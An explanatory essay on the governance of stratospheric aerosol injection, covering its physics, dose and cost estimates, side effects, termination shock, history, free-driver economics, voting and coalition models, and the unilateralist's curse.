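# Solar Geoengineering Governance and the Problem of Unilateral Deployment

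## What stratospheric aerosol injection is and how it became a policy question

Solar geoengineering means deliberately reflecting a little more sunlight back to space to cool the Earth. Official documents usually call it solar radiation modification or solar radiation management (SRM). Its most studied form is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), in which aircraft or another carrier would release sulphur dioxide or another material in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The resulting particles would spread widely and scatter sunlight. Scientists understand much less about a second method, marine cloud brightening, which would spray sea salt into low clouds over the ocean to make them whiter.

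Nobody has yet carried out SAI on a scale that would cool the planet. Governments have begun to discuss it because emissions are not falling fast enough. According to the Royal Society's policy briefing *Solar radiation modification* (2025), the decade to 2024 was about 1.24°C warmer than pre-industrial times, and present policies point to a peak of about 3.1°C this century. SAI could lower temperatures within a few years, and it looks cheap enough for one large state to pay for alone, but it would change the climate of every other state too. This combination creates the governance problem, which is most severe in unilateral deployment, when one state or other actor goes ahead without the agreement of the others it affects.

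### From gas to cooling

Sulphur dioxide, a gas that coal-fired power stations also emit, reacts in the stratosphere with hydroxyl radicals, which are short-lived fragments of water molecules. Over a month or so, most of it becomes sulphuric acid, which condenses into droplets less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, known as sulphate aerosols. Droplets of this size scatter sunlight efficiently, sending some of it back to space. They also absorb some infrared radiation, which warms the stratosphere and causes several of the side effects described below.

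Winds carry the droplets around the hemisphere in a few months, but seldom across the equator unless they were released close to it. An operation run from one northern country would therefore shade mainly the Northern Hemisphere.

Near the ground, cloud and rain remove sulphate within days or weeks. In the stratosphere it lasts one to two years, so a few per cent of the sulphur that people already emit at ground level could produce comparable cooling if injected there. But the aerosol is still short-lived compared with carbon dioxide, a fifth of which remains in the air a thousand years after its release. The operator would therefore have to renew the aerosol layer continually for as long as the world wanted the cooling.

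Nobody could know at the start how long SAI would have to continue. In the most hopeful scenario, which researchers call peak-shaving, governments cut emissions sharply and remove carbon dioxide from the air, while SAI offsets only the peak of the warming in the meantime. Even then, the Royal Society estimates that SAI would last from decades to centuries. If emissions stay high, the dose has to keep rising to hold the same temperature.

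### Pinatubo and the size of the dose

The best natural test was the June 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines, which injected sulphur dioxide into the tropical stratosphere. Estimates of the mass still differ. The Royal Society cites 10 to 18 million tonnes. *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (2006), the essay by atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen that set off the modern debate, uses 10 million tonnes of sulphur, equivalent to 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. By the middle of 1992 the Earth's surface had cooled by 0.3 to 0.5°C, and the effect disappeared within a few years.

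Pinatubo leaves little doubt that sulphur in the stratosphere cools the planet, but it is a poorer guide to the effects of injecting sulphur for decades. The eruption was a single pulse, and the oceans, which take years to respond, had barely begun to cool before the droplets fell out. Land cooled much faster than sea, so the pattern of cooling differed from what a steady programme would produce. Researchers can also learn almost nothing from eruptions about how SAI might alter slow natural cycles such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Eruptions are mainly useful for checking climate models. When the Raikoke volcano in the Kuril Islands released about 1.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 2019, researchers compared a British model's simulation of the plume with satellite observations, day by day, to test whether the model had the chemistry right.

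Estimates of the dose therefore depend on models. The Royal Society gives 8 to 16 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year for each 1°C of cooling, very roughly equivalent to a Pinatubo eruption every year. The range is wide for two reasons. First, it is uncertain how much sunlight a given mass of gas would turn away. Climate scientists measure this effect as radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre; the carbon dioxide added since pre-industrial times accounts for about +2.3. When modellers put the same 20 million tonnes a year into five climate models, the forcing ranged from -0.8 to -2. Second, it is uncertain how far temperature falls for a given forcing, which also affects every projection of global warming. Returns also diminish above roughly 10 to 20 million tonnes a year, because the droplets grow larger, scatter less light for their weight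 and drop out sooner.

These numbers are much less favourable than Crutzen's earlier ones. Crutzen started with the 6 million tonnes of Pinatubo's sulphur that were still aloft after six months and a calculated forcing of -4.5 watts. He scaled this linearly to 0.75 watts per million tonnes of sulphur, so 1 to 2 million tonnes of sulphur a year, or 2 to 4 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, would offset 1.4 watts of warming. Applying the same scaling to the five-model comparison gives 14 to 35 million tonnes for the same offset. Because small doses work better per tonne than large ones, the most responsive model would probably need somewhat less than 14 million, and the least responsive more than 35 million. Droplet size probably explains part of the gap. Crutzen expected continuous injection to produce smaller, longer-lived droplets than a volcano does, but later modelling suggests they would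 be larger.

The estimated cost has risen much less than the dose. Crutzen estimated $25 to 50 billion a year for his 1.4 watts, using prices from a 1992 report of the US National Academy of Sciences. The Royal Society reports a few tens of billions of dollars a year per degree, including development, based on studies that assume a purpose-built fleet of high-flying aircraft. Ignoring inflation, the estimated cost per tonne of sulphur dioxide put into the stratosphere has fallen from about $12,500 to a few thousand dollars.

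The published cost estimates rely on the same few studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. They also cover only the direct costs of making and flying the material, not any damage to other countries. Still, the figure would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more before money became the obstacle for a large economy. The Royal Society expects governance, ethics and the search for less harmful ways of deploying to matter more than finance.

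### What it leaves alone and what it may harm

SAI does nothing about carbon dioxide, so the oceans would keep absorbing it and becoming more acidic, which would continue to harm corals and shellfish.

Dimming the sun reduces global rainfall more than an equal cooling from lower greenhouse gas concentrations would, because sunlight drives evaporation more directly than the infrared radiation that greenhouse gases trap. As a result, no amount of SAI can return both global temperature and global rainfall to their earlier levels. Using enough to restore the temperature would leave the world somewhat drier than before.

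Where that shortfall occurs depends heavily on where the injection takes place. A belt of heavy rain circles the planet near the equator and moves north and south with the seasons, bringing the monsoons. If one hemisphere cools and the other does not, the belt shifts towards the warmer one. Volcanic eruptions in the northern hemisphere have been a leading cause of drought in the Sahel, on the southern edge of the Sahara, and SAI confined to the north could have the same effect year after year. Injection right at the equator avoids the shift but cuts rainfall in the equatorial belt. Most recent simulations therefore inject roughly equal amounts at about 30° north and 30° south, which removes much of the problem but not all of it. When researchers gave a British and an American model the same target of holding warming at 1.5°C, the models produced broadly similar temperatures but different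 regional changes in rain. This uncertainty matters because about 60% of the world's people live in the land monsoon regions of the northern hemisphere, where models are weak even without SAI.

The ozone layer would probably suffer too, though less than people once feared. Sulphate droplets provide surfaces on which chlorine, left over from the refrigerants that the Montreal Protocol phased out, destroys ozone. After Pinatubo, global ozone fell by about 2.5%, according to the figure Crutzen used. Chlorine levels are now falling, so this reaction will weaken. Warming of the stratosphere would also disturb ozone by changing the chemistry and winds there. Current modelling suggests that injection would delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole, which scientists otherwise expect around the middle of the century.

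This stratospheric heating can also affect the weather below. In all six models that one group examined, injection at the equator strengthened the winter westerlies over the North Atlantic, with more rain in northern Europe and less in the south. In two models that simulated injection further from the equator, most of the stratospheric heating that caused this effect disappeared.

Despite these harms, a world with SAI could still be better or worse than an equally carbon-rich world without it. The Royal Society concludes that a well-informed, globally coordinated deployment could ease many effects of climate change, including sea-level rise, wildfires and extreme rainfall, but that a careless one could make regional changes worse. Most of the encouraging results assume well-informed, coordinated deployment, so they may not apply to a state acting alone. A single state could physically inject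 aerosols evenly in both hemispheres if it had the bases and the competence. But a state that flew from its own territory, for its own benefit, would be deploying SAI in a way that causes harm in models.

### Termination shock

If a large deployment stopped suddenly, the droplets would be gone in a couple of years, but the carbon dioxide would remain. At least half of the masked warming would return within a decade, and after one or two decades the climate would be close to where it would have been without SAI. This rebound is called termination shock. It is dangerous because species and farms adapt far better to slow change than to abrupt change. The Royal Society calculates that suddenly ending SAI that masked only 0.4°C would cause faster warming than recent decades have seen. In a much-cited 2018 study, the ecologist Christopher Trisos and colleagues used four climate models to simulate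 injecting 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year from 2020 to 2070 and then stopping. After the injections stopped, temperatures over land and sea rose steeply back towards the levels expected without SAI.

Crutzen had counted the same property as a safety feature. He wrote that if unwelcome side effects appeared, the operation could stop at short notice and the atmosphere would recover within a few years. That is true of a young or small programme, but after half a century of injection while emissions kept rising, stopping would be more dangerous than continuing.

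Few scientists dispute the physics, but they disagree about how likely such a stop would be. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in a 2018 paper, *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, that researchers had studied the consequences at length but hardly examined the probability. An interruption of some months does little lasting damage, as the Royal Society accepts, so operators would have time to repair or replace equipment destroyed by an accident or attack. Every government would have a strong motive to want the injections resumed. Parker and Irvine thought the programme could survive all but the most extreme catastrophes if spare equipment was in store and a few powerful countries were committed to it.

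That is a good answer to sabotage and engineering failure, but a weaker one to great-power war or economic collapse, which could disable both the injections and the spare capacity when societies would be least able to cope with sudden warming. It is also weaker when stopping is a political choice. The Royal Society gives the example of a partner leaving a joint programme, and if injections stopped in only one hemisphere, the imbalance would cause regional harm of its own. Parker and Irvine's reassurance also depends on several strong states wanting the programme to continue. A lone deployer that had started against its rivals' wishes could not rely on them to keep it going, although they might step in if the alternative were a decade of rapid warming.

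### From the 1965 report to the Royal Society

The idea of dimming sunlight is about as old as official concern over carbon dioxide. The political scientist Ina Möller recounts three episodes in SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026), a collection of researchers' reflections published by a website on solar geoengineering. In 1965 scientific advisers to US President Lyndon Johnson suggested that spreading reflective particles across the oceans might counteract the greenhouse effect. In 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency judged stratospheric sulphur too uncertain and recommended adaptation. In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences devoted a section of a report to geoengineering and argued that it could be cheaper and easier to coordinate than broad emissions cuts.

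Meanwhile, the United States had used weather modification in war. Between 1967 and 1972 it secretly seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, hoping to prolong the monsoon and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. Cloud seeding affects local weather for hours and has little in common with SAI as a technique, but the program's exposure led to a treaty against hostile environmental modification and left a lasting suspicion of anyone who proposed to alter the weather or climate.

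By the 1990s most climate scientists avoided the subject. The taboo was informal and rested largely on the fear that discussing a technical remedy would relieve the pressure to cut emissions. The literature stayed tiny. Ben Kravitz, who now coordinates the main programme for comparing geoengineering models, told SRM360 that when he entered the field in 2007 he read every paper ever published on it in a couple of days. One of the few papers, published by Govindasamy Bala and Ken Caldeira in 2000, simulated dimming the sun by 1.8% to balance a doubling of carbon dioxide. The two effects largely cancelled each other in global temperature, even though they affect the atmosphere in different ways.

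Crutzen's essay made the subject more respectable. He had shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry for work on ozone, so nobody could dismiss him as a crank or an apologist for the oil industry. He argued that sulphate from burning fuel was killing more than 500,000 people a year but also cooling the planet. Governments were rightly cleaning it up, but doing so would remove some of the cooling that masked greenhouse warming. Crutzen proposed putting a small fraction of that sulphur in the stratosphere, where it would cool the planet with far less harm to people's lungs. He called this "by far not the best solution", and wrote that the possibility must not become an excuse for inadequate climate policy. He asked for research, first with models and then, depending on the results, through small tests in the atmosphere. He thought deployment should come only after proof of a net advantage, and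 above all if warming became rapid.

Some people opposed publishing even this essay after it had passed peer review, according to a companion piece by Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences. He considered their reasons sincere but not entirely scientific, and he supported publication. *Climatic Change* printed the essay in August 2006 with six critical commentaries. *Should we flood the air with sulfur?* (Stafford, 2006), a news report published shortly before the essay, described some of the early reaction as highly sceptical. Crutzen told Stafford that he had doubted such schemes until two years earlier and had turned to them out of "desperation" at the lack of action on emissions.

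Eleven years later, Lawrence and Crutzen (2017), in *Was breaking the taboo on research on climate engineering*, credited the journal's special section with helping to break the taboo and pointed to the growth in publications that followed. Crutzen had an interest in that conclusion, since the essay was his. Möller, writing in SRM360, gives him a smaller role. She notes that interest was already rising in 2003 and 2004, with workshops and reports from the US National Research Council, the US Defense Department and Britain's Tyndall Centre. A conference on "managing solar radiation", sponsored by NASA's Ames centre, met in the same year as the essay. She thinks these efforts mattered as much as the essay, perhaps more. The two accounts are broadly compatible. Institutions with money were already interested, and Crutzen made it respectable for academics to take part.

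The Royal Society's first report on the subject, *Geoengineering the climate*, followed in 2009. It distinguished removing carbon dioxide from the air from reflecting sunlight, both of which had been called geoengineering, and it expected the hardest problems of deployment to be social, legal and political. The academy's second report, in 2025, had much more modelling to draw on. It kept the abbreviation SRM but replaced "management" with "modification", because "management" implied more control than present knowledge allows. The Royal Society now has little doubt that SAI could lower the average global temperature. It is much less sure how much aerosol a given amount of cooling would require and which regions would lose rain, and it regards SAI as, at best, a supplement to cutting emissions. It adds that international talks on who might decide to use SAI remain at an early stage.

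## Free-driver economics and the incentive to act alone

If a large economy could afford to cool the planet, it matters who would want to do so and how much cooling they would want. Economists usually study this by comparing SAI with emissions cuts, because the two give states nearly opposite incentives.

A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but gets only a small share of the benefit, because the avoided warming helps everyone. Each country would therefore rather free ride, leaving the cuts to others, and too little gets done. Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman's 2012 essay *Playing God* gives the example of airline fares, which do not include the $20 of climate damage each passenger causes by flying across the country and back. Wagner and Weitzman coined the term "free driver" for the opposite case, in which one actor finds it worthwhile to carry out a cheap global intervention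 alone and so sets its level for everyone.

The economist Thomas Schelling had noticed the reversal much earlier. In *The economic diplomacy of geoengineering*, Schelling (1996) suggested that geoengineering might greatly simplify greenhouse policy. Cutting emissions requires national regulation and changes in how whole populations behave, whereas a stratospheric programme does not even need every country to take part. Governments would only have to decide what to do, how much to do, and who pays. Schelling saw this as a cost-sharing problem, of a kind governments already know how to handle. Later economists agreed with him about the simplicity but came to think that deciding how much to do was the hard part.

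Barrett (2007), in *The Incredible Economics of Geoengineering*, compares what each country would gain from geoengineering with the cost of the whole programme, C. If the largest gain, B₁, is greater than C, some country will probably try it. Any country whose own benefit exceeds C would rather act than see nobody act, so the one that acts need not be the one with the most to gain. If C is greater than B₁, no country will act alone, but a group whose combined benefits exceed C could still act. The group might never get started, since no member gains by moving first.

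Barrett's own figures do not always meet this condition. He put climate damage to the United States at about $2.5 billion a year, and cited estimates of $1 billion and $8 billion a year for geoengineering. At the lower cost the United States would have acted alone, and at the higher one it would have needed partners. Estimates of both damage and cost have since grown. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, put the cost of a full-scale programme at $10 to 20 billion a year, and in their model 2°C of warming costs about 1.8% of world output, or $1.8 trillion a year. A country that suffered one per cent of that damage would lose about $18 billion a year, roughly the cost of the programme. A large economy therefore meets Barrett's condition easily, but a small, badly exposed one may not, unless its damages are far higher than this average suggests.

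### How the most eager state sets the level

Barrett's inequality covers whether someone will act, but not how much cooling they will choose. Weitzman (2015) models that choice in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*. Each nation i has a preferred amount of cooling, xᵢ, but the whole world gets a single amount, y. If y is more than a nation wants, each of its citizens loses λ for every unit of excess. If y is less, each loses 1 − λ for every missing unit. The weight λ is the same for everyone, and Weitzman sets it above one half because he thinks too much geoengineering is probably more dangerous than too little. The model assumes that cooling costs nothing and that nobody can undo another nation's cooling.

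Any nation that wants more cooling can add it, and no nation can remove it, so the additions stop only when the most eager nation is satisfied. The final level of cooling is therefore the maximum of the xᵢ. Every other nation gets more than it wanted and so suffers the heavier kind of loss.

Suppose five states of equal population want 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5°C of cooling. Each state loses 2 units for every degree of cooling above what it wants and 1 unit for every degree below. In Weitzman's notation, λ is 2/3, with all losses multiplied by three to avoid fractions.

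| Cooling supplied | Loss to state wanting 0 | Wanting 0.2 | Wanting 0.5 | Wanting 0.8 | Wanting 1.5 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.2°C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.5°C | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 0.8°C | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | 4.1 |
| 1.5°C | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 9.0 |

The free driver sets 1.5°C, for a total loss of 9.0. The best level is 0.2°C, where the total loss is 2.6. The world would also do much better here with no geoengineering than with a free driver, but that result depends on these numbers. If the five states instead wanted 0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5°C, the total loss would be 4.2 with a free driver and 5.4 with no geoengineering. The damage a free driver does depends on how far its preferred level is from the levels other states want.

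### A vote that stops at the right place

Weitzman proposed a voting rule under which raising the level of cooling would need the approval of at least a share λ of voters, while lowering it would need only 1 − λ.

To see why this works, take a small increase in cooling from some level y, and let F be the share of people who already have as much cooling as they want. Each of them loses λ per unit, and everyone else gains 1 − λ. The increase lowers the total loss exactly when (1 − λ)(1 − F) > λF, which simplifies to 1 − F > λ. Since 1 − F is the share of people who want more cooling, a vote that requires a share larger than λ approves the increases that lower the total loss and rejects the rest.

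In the five-state example, the threshold λ is two thirds. Four of the five states support going from 0 to 0.2°C, so that passes. Only three (60%) support going any higher, so the process stops there. Cutting the level below 0.2°C would need a third of the votes, and only one state wants it. Weitzman's formal condition for the optimum gives the same result. The share of people wanting strictly less than the chosen level must be at most 1 − λ, and the share wanting that level or less must be at least 1 − λ. Here 1 − λ is 33%, and the two shares at 0.2°C are 20% and 40%. No other level meets both requirements.

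The rule also removes the advantage of having an extreme preference. If the most eager state wanted 4°C of cooling, free driving would produce 4°C, while the vote would still produce 0.2°C. That state would also gain nothing by exaggerating how much cooling it wants.

For the real world, Weitzman suggested, "somewhat arbitrarily" in his words, that an international assembly should need three-quarters of the vote to increase geoengineering but only a quarter to decrease it. Each country's vote would perhaps be weighted by population, and the assembly would have an executive to impose penalties and a court to settle disputes. If votes were weighted by population, India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's people, could force a reduction in any programme.

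Weitzman called the plan naive and admitted that he had no good answer to why countries would sign up. In the five-state example, for instance, the would-be free driver loses nothing if it acts alone and 1.3 if it accepts the vote. He thought countries would ideally fix the threshold before any of them knew which side of a dispute it would be on. He also saw a modest advantage over climate treaties, in that countries would not have to argue first about who pays.

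A more basic weakness is the assumption that everyone suffers equally from each degree of error. A vote reflects how many people want more cooling, but not how badly they need it. Suppose the state that wants 1.5°C faces lethal heat, and loses 10 rather than 1 for every missing degree. The total loss at 0.2°C is then 14.3, while the loss at 1.5°C remains 9.0, so 1.5°C becomes the best outcome for the world. The vote would still stop at 0.2°C. Weitzman acknowledges that his result depends on identical penalties, and that he cannot give them a strong foundation. The assumption is least plausible in the case people worry about most, a desperate country acting alone.

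### The laboratory test in Bologna

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested whether people behave this way. They put 144 students at the University of Bologna in teams of two, each representing a country. The instructions referred only to "production", not climate. In every round a team started with 150 tokens, paid 4 for each unit it produced, and lost 10 for each unit by which total production differed from the team's ideal. A third of the teams had an ideal of 2, a third of 6 and a third of 10, and everyone knew the numbers. Unlike in Weitzman's model, overproduction and underproduction reduced a team's tokens equally.

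The experiment had two treatments. In the baseline, teams could produce between 0 and 15 units. In the other, they could also produce negative amounts, down to −15, which represented counter-geoengineering, or action to cancel another party's cooling. All teams played five baseline rounds in pairs, then five more in the same pairs under their own treatment. The pairs then merged into groups of six teams, two with each ideal, for the last 15 rounds. The best total for a group of six was 6 units.

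| Groups of six teams | Baseline | With countering |
|---|---|---|
| Average total production | 9.8 | 5.97 |
| Predicted earnings, as share of the best possible | 87% | 67% |
| Actual earnings, as share of the best possible | 82% | 34% |
| Average earnings of teams with ideal 2 / 6 / 10 | 70 / 109 / 115 | 33 / 67 / 23 |

The baseline result closely matches the theory. The teams that wanted 10 did 86% of the production, often splitting it exactly in half, and brought the total almost to 10. They earned about 65% more than the teams that wanted 2.

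When teams could counter each other, the average total was almost ideal, but the outcome was still very poor. The theory predicted that the teams at either extreme would produce the maximum in opposite directions, which would be costly but keep the total stable at 6. Instead, teams held back, perhaps hoping to avoid escalation. This made them hard to predict, and they kept misjudging one another. The total hit 6 in only 4.4% of rounds. It was zero or below in about 23% and 15 or above in about 16%. These swings cost 44% of the best possible earnings, compared with 22% for wasted effort. The swings became smaller as the teams gained experience, but never disappeared.

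By the payoff formula, a group of six that never produced anything would have earned 75% of the maximum. So groups in this game earned more with free driving than they would have by abstaining, and far less than either amount when anyone could counter anyone.

Pairs behaved similarly in the baseline. In the second set of five rounds, the more eager team produced 91% of the total, which was close to that team's ideal. Theory predicted that pairs would earn 85 to 94% of the best possible earnings, depending on how far apart their ideals were. When countering was allowed, pairs wasted more effort than groups of six but anticipated each other much better, so swings cost them only 8%. The total fell outside the range of the teams' ideals 52% of the time in groups of six, compared with 26% in pairs.

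The free-driving result looks solid, since theory predicted it and it appeared in groups of both sizes. I put less weight on the exact size of the losses from countering. Only six groups of six played each treatment, and teams could not talk to one another, as governments would. Some of the disorder also came from partners within a team failing to agree, which affected 16% of outcomes with countering and 3% without.

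### Agreements and exclusive clubs

Governments that foresaw such a tug-of-war might prefer to negotiate. *Strategic Implications of Counter-Geoengineering* (Heyen, Horton and Moreno-Cruz, 2018) examines whether the threat of counter-geoengineering could overcome the free-driver problem. *Exploring the stability of solar geoengineering agreements* (Lehmann, 2023) studies a simplified version with two players, one that wants a cooler planet and one that wants a warmer one. Each player's loss is the squared distance from its preferred temperature, plus a risk term z(g₁² + g₂²), where g₁ and g₂ are the two interventions and z is how dangerous the players think geoengineering is.

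Suppose one side wants 2 degrees of cooling, the other wants 1 degree of warming, and z is 1. Without an agreement, the first cools by 5/3 of a degree and the second warms by 4/3, so three units of effort produce a third of a degree of net cooling. If they agreed on that temperature and shared the work, a third of a unit would be enough. The first side's loss would fall from 7.3 to 2.8 and the second's from 6.3 to 1.8.

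Such a deal lasts only if both sides care enough about the future, because each could gain for a while by cheating before the other retaliated. Lehmann found that more extreme preferences do not make the best deal less stable, but a higher perceived risk does. If both sides think geoengineering is riskier, they would use less of it after the deal broke down, so a breakdown is a weaker punishment for cheating.

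Lehmann presents the benefits of cooperation as a sharp contrast with Weitzman, but the contrast comes mostly from assuming that the side wanting warmth can counteract cooling as strongly as the other side can produce it. Without this assumption, the free driver has little reason to bargain. The model also assumes that cheating is always detected, and Lehmann accepts that the incentives would change radically if it could go undetected.

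When more than two countries are involved, it also matters which of them take part in the decision. Katharine Ricke, Juan Moreno-Cruz and Ken Caldeira argued in a 2013 paper, *Strategic Incentives for Climate Geoengineering to Exclude Broad Participation*, that a coalition strong enough to deploy would want to keep others out. Countries in a climate treaty want others to join because each new member shares the burden, but recruiting them is hard. In a cooling coalition the burden is small, so a new member would contribute little money while adding a different view of what the temperature should be.

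If the three most eager of the five states formed a club and minimised their own combined loss, they would choose a level between 0.5 and 0.8°C and lose 1.3 in total. If they admitted the other two and minimised the loss of all five, the level would drop to 0.2°C and the original three would lose 2.2 in total. The three would therefore do better to exclude the other two, provided those two could not stop them.

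The threat of deployment might also change what countries do about emissions. In *The Tuvalu Syndrome*, Millard-Ball (2011) modelled a "rogue nation" that could credibly threaten to geoengineer alone, and showed that this threat could strengthen emissions cuts and even sustain a climate treaty that every country joins. Cutting emissions limits warming, which gives the rogue nation less reason to act, so countries that fear its geoengineering have a new reason to cut. But this works only if they fear the geoengineering more than they dislike paying for the cuts.

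### The geoengineering put

Financial markets could react to a free driver decades before it acts. Hartzmark and Shue treat the prospect of SAI as a put option on the climate. A put option limits its owner's losses in a falling market by letting them sell an asset at a fixed price. In their account, investors can similarly expect somebody to cap the temperature once warming becomes bad enough.

In their model, the country that would act alone is highly vulnerable, perhaps in South Asia or around the Persian Gulf, where combined heat and humidity have already come close to the limit of human survival in places. They argue that sanctions might not deter a government facing millions of deaths. Cooling starts when warming reaches 2°C and then holds the temperature there. If the operators provided less cooling, the vulnerable country would make up the difference itself. The 2°C trigger is an assumption,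 and the model does not cover whether other states would prevent the deployment.

Carbon dioxide keeps accumulating while solar geoengineering masks the warming it causes. Hartzmark and Shue call this hidden warming "ecological debt". If deployment stops, the warming returns quickly, which is known as a termination shock. They assume a 0.5% chance each year that the programme ends, after which it never restarts and the economy permanently loses productivity. The loss grows with the debt, from about 1% if carbon dioxide is at 600 parts per million when the programme ends to 12.5% at 800. Deployment begins at 512 parts per million in their model, compared with about 427 today.

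The prospect of a cap already makes fossil fuel companies 6.5% more valuable than they would be without it, and lowers the best carbon tax by 3.4%. At the moment of deployment, the cap raises the companies' value by 59% and lowers the tax by 45%. Both effects reverse later, once carbon dioxide passes about 665 parts per million. An extra tonne then does more harm than it would in a world without geoengineering, because it makes a possible termination worse, and fossil fuel companies become worth less. Just after deployment, termination risk adds only about 0.005 percentage points to the yearly return investors require from fossil fuel shares.

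A solar geoengineering programme is hard to wind down once it has started. The model includes two inventions that could help, cheap fusion power and large-scale carbon removal, which take an average of 40 and 50 years to arrive. Even if the world had both at 650 parts per million, it would have only a 64% chance of winding the programme down before it was abruptly terminated, because removing the carbon takes decades.

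Overall, Hartzmark and Shue find that having geoengineering available raises welfare slightly, by the equivalent of 0.015% of consumption today and 0.19% at the point of deployment. The gain becomes a loss if programmes last only about 25 years on average and even a fairly early stop is costly. It also does so above 831 parts per million.

These figures have little bearing on the conflict that worried Weitzman, because the model adds up welfare for a single global household and so cannot show one country gaining at another's expense. It also leaves out any harm the programme does while it is running, such as lost rainfall. That omission helps explain why the best of the policies Hartzmark and Shue compare is to start immediately and prevent all further warming. The vulnerable country acts too late by that standard, while Weitzman's free driver does too much, largely because the two models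 include different harms.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The basic free-driver model assumes that countries care only about temperature. Lehmann cites research suggesting that India, Brazil and Indonesia would gain from less sunlight, while Germany, Britain, Canada and Russia would probably lose. But a country could welcome the cooling and still object to the injections' effect on its monsoon. Two countries could also want the same temperature and disagree about which hemisphere to inject in. This is a bigger problem for Weitzman's voting rule than for his warning, since the rule needs preferences that lie along a single line. If countries vote on injections in the north and the south separately, there may be no stable result, because one plan can beat a second, the second a third, and the third the first. The model also assumes that each country knows its own interest. If some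 misjudge it, that is a separate reason to expect too much cooling, even among countries that want the same thing.

When a country's losses rise in proportion to the distance from its ideal, as in Weitzman's model and the Bologna game, cost determines whether it acts alone but not how far it goes. Each unit cost the Bologna teams 4 to produce and saved the eager teams 10, so those teams produced enough to reach their ideal. If the cost had been above 10, they would have produced nothing on their own. If instead the first degree of cooling is worth more to a country than the last, a moderate cost would make the free driver stop somewhat short of its ideal.

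The assumption that other countries do not respond is much harder to defend. In the five-state example, the four states that did not choose 1.5°C lose a total of 9.0 at that level, but would lose only 1.3 at 0.2°C. So they should be willing to spend up to 7.7 to hold the level at 0.2°C, while the free driver would give up only 1.3 by agreeing. They could spend it on sanctions or force, if they have the means, or pay the free driver to stop. If the losses translate into money, any payment between 1.3 and 7.7 leaves everyone better off than free driving does.

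Weitzman's model excludes such payments, and a bargain of this kind would remove most of the damage in the model. But it would also reward any country that built a fleet of aircraft, or exaggerated how much cooling it wanted, just to collect the money. The four paying states would also have to divide the bill, and each would hope the others would cover it.

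## The unilateralist's curse and acting on one's own estimate

Even if every government wanted only what was best for the world, one might deploy solar geoengineering when it should not. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet with sulphate aerosols. Each nation judges separately whether the benefits would outweigh the harms. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits are larger and goes ahead, and the global average temperature drops by almost 1°C.

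All twenty nations want the same thing and differ only in their estimates, but the nation with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the group takes it too often. They adapted the idea from auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's worth.

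A free driver, by contrast, acts because its interests differ from those of other countries. Knowing exactly what SAI would do would solve the unilateralist's curse, but it would not stop a free driver from acting. A government could have both problems at once, and if it were acting for its own benefit, it would probably claim to be acting for the world's benefit.

### The chance that somebody gets it wrong

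Let V\* be the true value of deployment to the world. Nobody knows V\*, so each government relies on an estimate, equal to V\* plus a random error that is independent of the other governments' errors. It deploys if its estimate is above zero. If V\* is negative, a government deploys by mistake when its error is larger than −V\*. Let F(d) be the probability that an error is no larger than d. Each government then has probability p = 1 − F(−V\*) of making this mistake, and the probability that at least one of N governments makes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

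Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V\* is −1, so that deployment does harm equal to one standard deviation of error. A single government would then deploy by mistake about 16% of the time. The table gives the chance of a mistaken deployment for this and other values of V\*.

| True value of deployment | 1 state able to act | 2 states | 5 states | 10 states | 20 states |
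|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 31% | 52% | 84% | 97.5% | over 99% |
| −1 | 16% | 29% | 58% | 82% | 97% |
| −2 | 2% | 5% | 11% | 21% | 37% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2.7% |

Twenty is probably too many for SAI. Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection*, count ten states with the technical means to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century. Only the United States and China could do it over other nations' objections, according to Harvard's Salata Institute, which announced the paper. If V\* is −1, the chance of a mistake is 82% with ten states and 29% with two.

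One argument for research is that it could reduce the errors in governments' estimates. The table measures harm relative to the typical error, so if better science halved that error for every government, a deployment at −1 would move to −2, and the chance that at least one of ten states would make a mistake would fall from 82% to 21%. The benefit would be smaller if the research also made more states capable of deploying.

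The errors in the model are symmetric, so no government leans towards optimism. The bias appears only in the group, because one mistaken "yes" is enough to cause a deployment, while a good deployment fails to happen only if every government mistakenly says no. With five governments and a V\* of +1, all five would mistakenly say no about once in 10,000 times. The highest estimate in a group becomes less reliable as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, under which the majority verdict of reasonably competent, independent judges becomes more reliable with more judges.

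The curse is milder when actors can undo a mistake. The operators of an SAI programme could do so in its first years, when stopping would not cause a large termination shock. But they would have to recognise the harm in time, and other states might suffer a run of bad monsoons before anyone agreed on the cause.

### Sharing evidence, raising the bar and deferring

As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which each actor should become less likely to act alone, to the point where the group would no longer be expected to act too often. The simplest way to do this is to share data and reasoning so that governments' estimates converge before anyone acts. This may fail if governments keep information secret or still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

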